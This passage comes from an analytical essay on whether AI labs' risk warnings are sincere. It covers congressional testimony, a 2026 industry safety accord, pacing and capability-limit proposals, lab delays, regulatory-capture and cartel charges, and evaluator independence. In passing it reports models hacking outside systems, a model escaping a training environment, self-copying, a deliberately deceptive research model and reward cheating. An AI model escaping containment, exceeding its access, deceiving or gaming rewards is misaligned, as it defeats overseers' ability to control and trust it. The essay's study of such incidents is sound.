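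He spent most of his time on the biological risk, which he thought was both serious and close. He wanted the government to protect the supply of advanced chips, require testing of powerful new models and pay for research into better tests. His prepared testimony gave no probability for the threat to humanity, although in a podcast interview the same year he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilization at 10 to 25 percent. (Nolan describes this figure as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is narrower than what he said.)

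Amodei's testimony at that hearing is better evidence of what he believed than a sentence in a prospectus three years later, because no law required him to bring up a threat to humanity. But he also had an interest in how Congress regulated his company.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". On September 29, 2026, he signed it with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of checks:

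1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
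4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. The accord's stated aim is "a positive future for the American people and the world". Neither Mascellino nor the Indian news agency IANS, which quotes the accord at length, reports any mention of extinction, existential risk or a lasting loss of control. The accord comes closest to these subjects in its line about unintended hacking, which followed the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

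The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord's text states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

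The third and fourth layers would improve on a lab checking its own work, because a board that receives an outside auditor's report can't easily claim ignorance later. But the published accounts include no common standard for passing an audit, and no point at which a company would have to stop training a model. A company could carry out all four layers and still decide that a dangerous result was acceptable.

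The joint statement's omission of extinction reveals little about what the signatories believe, because the text had to suit a president who had called such fears "a hoax" and Huang, who had called them a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware. Musk and Amodei signed it even though their own estimates of the danger are high. A warning in a prospectus may also reveal little about what a company believes, because lawyers have reasons to include it.

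### What changes with the audience

Biological misuse is the most consistent theme. Altman and Amodei both raised it in the Senate, Anthropic lists it for investors, and the accord covers it. AI that gets past its limits also comes up each time. Altman testified about a model that copies itself, and the accord includes unintended hacking. The companies accepted in both 2023 and 2026 that outsiders should check their models.

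The most extreme outcomes are the first to be left out. Amodei told senators about a possible threat to all of humanity, and Anthropic told investors about it too, but Altman used a vaguer phrase in the Senate. The accord does not mention the subject, and it is unclear whether either company tried to include it. Government power to enforce rules was also missing by 2026. Altman had asked Congress for an agency that could revoke a lab's license, but three years later OpenAI signed a document that nobody can enforce. Amodei asked for binding rules again in November.

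These formal statements include almost no probabilities. Executives give them in interviews and employees post them online, but investors and lawmakers mostly hear that something "could" happen. A senator deciding whether to require licenses, or a fund manager deciding whether to buy, would want to know whether "could" means one chance in a thousand or one in four. Amodei has publicly given an estimate near the top of that range, but it appears in neither his prepared testimony nor the reported warnings in his company's prospectus.

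## If the labs believe the danger is real, why do they keep building?

Anthropic warned investors of existential risks, raised $81.3 billion from them and kept developing new models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also keep building, though their leaders have called the danger real too. The labs' leaders offer four main arguments: others would build advanced AI anyway, safety research needs the strongest models, a careful lab in the lead improves its rivals' behavior, and the benefits are too large to give up. In 2026, some of these leaders began asking the whole industry to slow down.

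### Others will build it anyway

Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules that govern it. The argument also applies within the US, because OpenAI and Google would continue if Anthropic stopped. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. One lab's departure would therefore probably delay dangerous AI by months at most.

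The claim about China is harder to test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs seem to make up the difference by training on the output of American models, copying methods that have already worked, and buying training data a few months later, when it is cheaper. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

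Sixteen is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling of computing power corresponds to about three months. American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American labs' computing power or methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. The evidence is thin, and China is closest in agentic coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. Still, it looks as if American labs could slow down for some months without losing their lead, but could not halt for several years.

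The argument about China is therefore a reason for the United States to stay ahead, which it could do for a while at a slower pace. It doesn't explain why Anthropic has to keep up with OpenAI. People can also keep acting on the argument after the facts behind it have changed. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb, but when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany wasn't close to having one, only Joseph Rotblat left for that reason. A lab that relies on this argument should be able to say how large a lead would be enough for it to slow down.

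### Safety research needs the strongest models

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) describes an experiment that shows why Anthropic wanted advanced models of its own. Evan Hubinger's team was working on a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that it might disappear because it was inefficient. Nobody could find out without a model capable of deceiving people.

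Amodei uses similar reasoning to explain why he thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. He writes that studying alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If safety researchers can still learn so much from them, they don't need stronger ones yet. Amodei accepts this and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, so his reasoning now favors slowing down rather than building faster.

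Safety researchers don't all have to work for companies that train frontier models, because labs could give outsiders deeper access to their existing models. People inside the labs do currently learn things that others can't, but that is because the labs limit outsiders' access.

### A careful leader can pull its rivals along

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, almost without fail. There is some evidence for this. After Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, other leading labs released similar documents, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Soon after Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work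 inside Anthropic, Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Rivals seem less willing to copy practices that lose them customers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply from Amodei to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Amodei says that competitors advertise their looser biology filters to win business from Anthropic, and that, as far as he knows, no other frontier lab has followed Anthropic in refusing to serve companies under Chinese control.

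Another drawback of the strategy, which Amodei acknowledges, is that it works best for the company in front, but being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate". In Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the commentator Liron Shapira makes the related complaint that when a company known for caution builds such systems, everyone else feels entitled to build them.

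The industry's history gives these critics some support. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead in AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first, and Musk presented xAI in 2023 as a safer alternative to both OpenAI and Google. Each attempt to improve on the existing labs also added a competitor. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race in which teams can gain speed by neglecting safety, and found that adding teams can make disaster more likely.

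Amodei argues that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. This is very hard to check because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Despite its care, Anthropic has had accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organizations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google between May and September. Anthropic reported its three cases itself after reviewing 141,000 test runs, whereas Google disclosed three after questions from the Wall Street Journal.

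### The benefits are too large to forgo

Amodei thinks that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits. He expects that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and Brockman, also cites new businesses and stronger national security as benefits.

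This is a good argument against giving up advanced AI forever, but a weaker one against a short delay, partly because regulation also slows new drugs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a candidate drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that without reform AI would overload the system. If so, delaying a model by six months might barely change when patients get a new drug, and faster clinical trials could help them more. Existing models can also keep contributing to research during the delay.

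### When every lab gives the same reasons

| Reason | If one lab relies on it | If every lab relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Others will build it anyway | Largely true, since its exit would probably cost the field only months | Each lab is one of the "others" that its rivals cite |
| Safety research needs the strongest models | Sound when existing models can't show the problem | A few labs with good outside access would be enough |
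| A careful leader pulls rivals along | Possible, at the cost of speeding up the field | Only one can lead, so all of them speed up |
| The benefits are too large to forgo | Weak, since rivals would supply most of them | Sound, since the benefits would be lost if nobody built it |

Suppose five equally matched labs are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If one stops, the others hire its staff and take its customers, and the chance falls to 9.5 percent. If all five slow down, it falls to 2 percent. With these invented numbers, each lab could truthfully say that stopping on its own would achieve little, even though the five could remove four-fifths of the risk by all slowing down.

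A single lab also can't easily combine the first reason in the table, that others would build advanced AI anyway, with the last, that AI could deliver cures. If others would build it anyway, they would also deliver the cures, so the world wouldn't lose much if one company left. The lab would have to show that its own participation makes the outcome safer, and only the arguments about safety research and leadership are meant to show that.

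When everyone would be better off slowing down but nobody gains by doing it alone, the usual remedy is an agreement or a law that covers them all. The labs' leaders began asking for roughly this in 2026.

### From aircraft to nuclear materials

In June, Amodei decided that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported were no longer enough. He proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which regulators test because a badly designed one can kill many people. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

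He added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten all of humanity. Such systems would call for stricter rules, but he didn't want to design those rules too early or specify what evidence would justify them. That same week, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model to date, according to The Decoder.

The comparison with aircraft was incomplete, because the June proposal focused on keeping dangerous models from reaching customers. A month later, the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a model could do damage during testing, before release. By November, Amodei wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well.

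In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and political tools for this, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Senior leaders signed too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

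### The September call to slow down

Altman had already raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On September 12, Amodei called for slower progress in three steps:

- each frontier lab gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees;
- labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult;
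- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, because the other steps need partners. Amodei specified that pacing would not mean halting training.

Musk replied "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry had to pace frontier development, and Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Hassabis thought the essay pointed toward the right path but left details to work out. None of them promised to train models more slowly. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would not meet Amodei's main request, which was to slow development.

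Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. But the White House later took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit that takes effect while one company is ahead could preserve that company's lead, whatever its motives. This risk is a reason for a public body to set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are a bad idea.

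### Speed limits and how to measure speed

In his November essay, Amodei moved toward supporting binding law. Mathur summarizes his five principles in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*: risk assessments before training or internal use, mandatory independent testing, evaluators inside the labs, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace. Under his proposal, regulators could stop a model that reached a set level of capability without matching gains in safety. He also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

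Amodei suggested limiting recursive self-improvement by waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much more powerful model help develop its successor. That would allow at most about four to six generations a year, but progress could still accelerate if the improvements between generations grew. The wait would give people time to examine each model, but they would need the power to extend it if they found a problem.

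On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. At the first limit, the main requirement would be that people could still monitor the model's behavior. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep careful labs from falling behind careless ones.

A shared limit requires a common measure, and eight days earlier Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, the same as a blind guess among four words. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better.

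Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on this one. Labs measure the loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text. It doesn't capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for doing tasks well. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on an index that Anthropic uses to measure general capability:

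| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule banning any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. IT之家 reports that Kaplan also expected labs to game such a limit or put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to cheat. Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses to define a frontier model.

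Kaplan's objections are convincing against using perplexity as the only measure, but Pachocki, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI all wanted to use it alongside others. Kaplan would combine capability tests with outside auditors, a delay before labs use a new model to build the next one, and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. This combination would be harder to game, but also harder for labs to agree on.

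IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki left open what milestone a lab would have to reach before passing a limit and who would check. Publishing progress could also encourage labs to take more risks, as teams did in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman when they knew more about each other's capabilities. But no agreement can work unless someone can verify what the labs are doing, so there is a good argument for giving the most sensitive figures to a regulator or auditor rather than to competitors.

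### Why not just stop?

No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to train another model, and a company that fears its next one can choose not to build it. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also gives its directors room to put safety ahead of profit. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is very demanding, because someone could think that safe AI is possible and still expect the industry's actual plans to fail. In 2025, Amodei himself put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent.

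The labs reply that stopping alone would give up their influence and leave the frontier to less careful companies. That is partly right, but a lab also has options short of stopping. It can delay a training run, keep its most capable model in isolation or stay slightly behind the leader. A leading lab's slowdown might also affect rivals more than the five-lab example suggests, because they too copy whoever is in front. And if a company gave up revenue because of its fears, others could hardly dismiss its warnings as advertising.

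### Why not ban superintelligence?

Other critics think pacing is far too weak. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the country has comprehensive federal rules. Sanders compares pacing to easing off the gas pedal while driving toward a cliff. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short and that his plan would still let progress accelerate dramatically.

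Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, which depends on tests. But a ban on superintelligence would also require someone to judge when a system had become superintelligent. That would be hard, because AI already beats people at many intellectual tasks and remains worse at others. The pause on advanced development would partly avoid this difficulty if it covered every new frontier model.

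A ban would have one clear advantage over the labs' proposals, because it would bind every US company without relying on them to volunteer, but it would not bind China. If the American lead is about seven months, or somewhat more than a year without copying, that lead could buy time to negotiate a treaty but could not sustain a permanent US ban. Supporters of a ban therefore need an international agreement even more than supporters of pacing do.

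How convincing someone finds the case for a ban depends mostly on how likely they think developers are to learn to control superintelligence. Amodei thinks they can, given time, but if he is wrong, slowing down only delays the disaster.

### What the labs promised

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. This was a large commitment, but the amount was fixed, so it would be only 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power if the total grew tenfold. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received close to the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's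 requests for computing power.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, and to define each level of safeguards before its models reached the one below. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied level 3 safeguards without having fully defined level 4. Obsolete reports that a spokesperson called the original policy outdated and pointed to a 2024 revision. By then, Anthropic had set out which capabilities would require level 4, but not the detailed warning signs it had promised.

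A bigger change came with version 3 of the policy. Mowshowitz quotes Calvin's complaint that it abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. There is a case for flexibility, since a company can't foresee every situation, but a promise to stop is most useful when stopping has become difficult, which is also when a company will most want flexibility.

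In Anthropic's sample week in July, about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share was about 12 percent for research carried out by AI. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. The 6 percent is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20 percent, which was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured. Even so, 6 percent is a small share for a company that gives safety research as a reason to build frontier models. One week can't show a trend, and Anthropic expects the figures to shift if labs coordinate on pacing.

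### What the labs delayed

| Action in 2026 | What the lab held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos-class models to selected partners | General release | From February to June |
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and testing of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 |
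| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Indefinitely, though GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security significantly delayed OpenAI's research, and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The September pause came after a model escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI was therefore mostly reacting to failures, whereas Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

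Delaying a release and delaying training reduce different risks. Withholding a finished model from the public makes misuse harder, but the model can still escape during testing or help build its successor. Only some of the delays in the table slowed the growth of the labs' own capabilities, and Anthropic's delay is partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research will continue and make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

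The labs kept releasing models throughout. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Its policy calls for a halt at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training and tightened its security, and by early September it had launched GPT-6 Astra. It may have followed its policy, but it also judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 three weeks before announcing its training delay.

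Research also sped up. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that publishing the details could show other labs how to go faster, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

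A six-week delay is small next to that acceleration. Even if Anthropic did no research for six weeks of a year, at double speed it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92, or about 1.8 times its previous yearly progress.

The delays show that a lab can slow down on its own without ruining its business. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the training delay. But all the delays were voluntary, and each company decided when to resume.

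Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI doubts that Anthropic wants binding limits. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have done none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay and would have restricted both state laws and the government's power to block dangerous models. In the reply Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. He has since promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the strong bill Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

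## Are the warnings a business strategy?

Bullock's suggestion would test whether Anthropic really wants the binding limits it has called for. Many critics on the right and the left suspect that the labs issue warnings because the warnings are good for business. They make five different charges, each describing a different way to profit:

- Regulation could burden smaller rivals more than the companies that asked for it. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the established firms it should restrain.
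- An agreement to slow down could work as a cartel, since each lab could spend less if the others did too.
- A warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful the product is.
- Government approval could shield a lab from lawsuits when its models do damage.
- Talk of extinction could distract people from the harm that AI already causes.

### Rules that smaller rivals can't afford

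In October 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

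Sacks is right that regulation can favor large companies over small ones. If following a law costs $5 million a year regardless of a company's size, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but half the revenue of a startup with $10 million. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this kind of benefit.

Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei rejected the charge a week later, arguing that hurting startups would make no sense for a company that sells to tens of thousands of them. That is a good argument about startups that buy AI, but not about those that hope to train a rival to Claude.

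California's SB 53 fits Sacks's description poorly, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It could still help Anthropic against large rivals. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, says it writes the labs' voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field". Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little new work from it, while a large competitor that had done less would have to catch up. But someone who sincerely believed every lab needed such a framework would also want this result.

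The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry's power, worries that regulation will be too weak. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, its leaders Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) fear a federal law that requires companies to disclose a few things and stops states from asking for more. They give the example of Washington State, where activists wanted to ban police use of facial recognition. Microsoft supported a milder law with optional audits, and that law passed.

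SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report, so it looks more like the law AI Now fears than the one Sacks describes. KQED made a similar judgment in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. But unlike the federal law AI Now fears, SB 53 doesn't stop other states from going further.

### What the labs did when lawmakers wrote real rules

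In 2022, OpenAI repeatedly told European officials that the EU's AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that carried strict transparency and human oversight requirements. Perrigo (2023) obtained documents on this lobbying through freedom of information requests and reported on them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment on AI output that could pass for human work, and the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include it. By then, Altman was touring world capitals to call for global regulation. He had said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, but soon took this back.

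A company hoping to hurt its competitors with heavy rules would have welcomed the stricter version, so this episode is evidence against the simplest theory of regulatory capture. It fits AI Now's complaint better, because OpenAI resisted rules on products it was already selling while its chief executive asked for rules on far more powerful systems. However, a person could have sincerely held both positions, because GPT-3 did not threaten human survival.

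SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is a fairer test because it concerned the catastrophic harms that the labs had described. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against such harms and to be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter that supported federal regulation instead. State senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, replied that the letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Fifteen months before the letter, Altman had told Congress that regulation was "essential", as Brennan and colleagues point out. Meta, Microsoft and Google also sent lawmakers long letters, and The Markup (2024) describes the tech giants as vocal opponents.

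Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and got some of them. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* reports that on the day OpenAI sent its letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Musk also backed the bill publicly, but Newsom vetoed it.

When Wiener tried again with the milder SB 53, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it, KQED reported. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, according to AINews' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European standards instead of separate state rules.

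New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In June 2025, Clark complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, an unlikely objection if he wanted regulation to burden them. The governor signed the bill in December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. By then, both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Quartz noted that Amodei's January essay cited the two state laws as early templates.

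The companies and their leaders have also funded opposite sides in elections. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. OpenAI described Brockman's donations as personal. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules.

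These donations look more like a dispute, in which Anthropic wants moderate rules and much of the industry wants fewer, than a single industry plan to get itself regulated. More of the early money went toward preventing regulation, and some of it came from a leader of a lab that had called for regulation. Anthropic's $20 million gift doesn't prove the company is sincere, because a company could also spend that much to get rules that suit it.

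### An agreement that would save money

Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a year on new models only because the other does, and they split the market evenly either way. If both agree to skip a year, each saves $10 billion and keeps its customers, who wait longer for better AI. Ending the race this way could make AI safer as well as more profitable.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the labs like the idea of a joint slowdown because it would help their profits. OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue, because its costs rose faster. A joint slowdown would let labs cut spending on training without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. The article adds that outside verification would prevent labs from cheating on the agreement, much as published prices once helped railroads stop one another from discounting.

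This shows that the labs have a motive but not that they have formed a cartel. An honest safety agreement would need verification just as much. A slowdown could also cost the labs money, because investors who paid high prices for their shares expect rapid growth.

Sacks made the cartel charge himself on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei's call for pacing. By then, he chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In a post quoted by Townhall (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He said that slowing down would earn them goodwill, and that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

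Anthropic partly met this challenge in November when it delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals. But refusing to slow down alone is weaker evidence of insincerity than Sacks suggests, because a sincerely worried lab would also refuse if it expected a less careful competitor to take its place, just as a lab that only wanted a cartel would.

Five days after Sacks's post, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the home of xAI's Grok) in federal court in Northern California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported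 Amodei's essay on the day he published it. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, they also cite the July letter on pacing as a sign that coordination began earlier.

Good intentions would not necessarily protect the companies. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had barred engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering could endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Still, the subscribers would have to prove that there was an agreement, and none of the three executives who praised Amodei's essay promised to train models more slowly. Amodei had also openly asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow some conversations about safety, which someone setting up an illegal cartel would be unlikely to do. Altman weakened that defense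 somewhat by replying that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the subscribers don't object to a lab slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their case also doesn't depend on the danger being imaginary. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

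### Are the outside evaluators independent?

Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators labs should let in. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Part of this is easy to confirm. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that its staff includes former Anthropic employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) points out that METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with lab employees.

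The money is harder to trace. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs, although the companies give it free use of their models. The American Conservative says METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The foundation isn't on METR's public list of donors, but the list is incomplete.

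In September, the blogger Kevin Bass traced METR's money to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had put his Anthropic shares into a charitable vehicle. Protos repeated the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but did not check it. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and the head of Coefficient Giving says his organization did not receive them.

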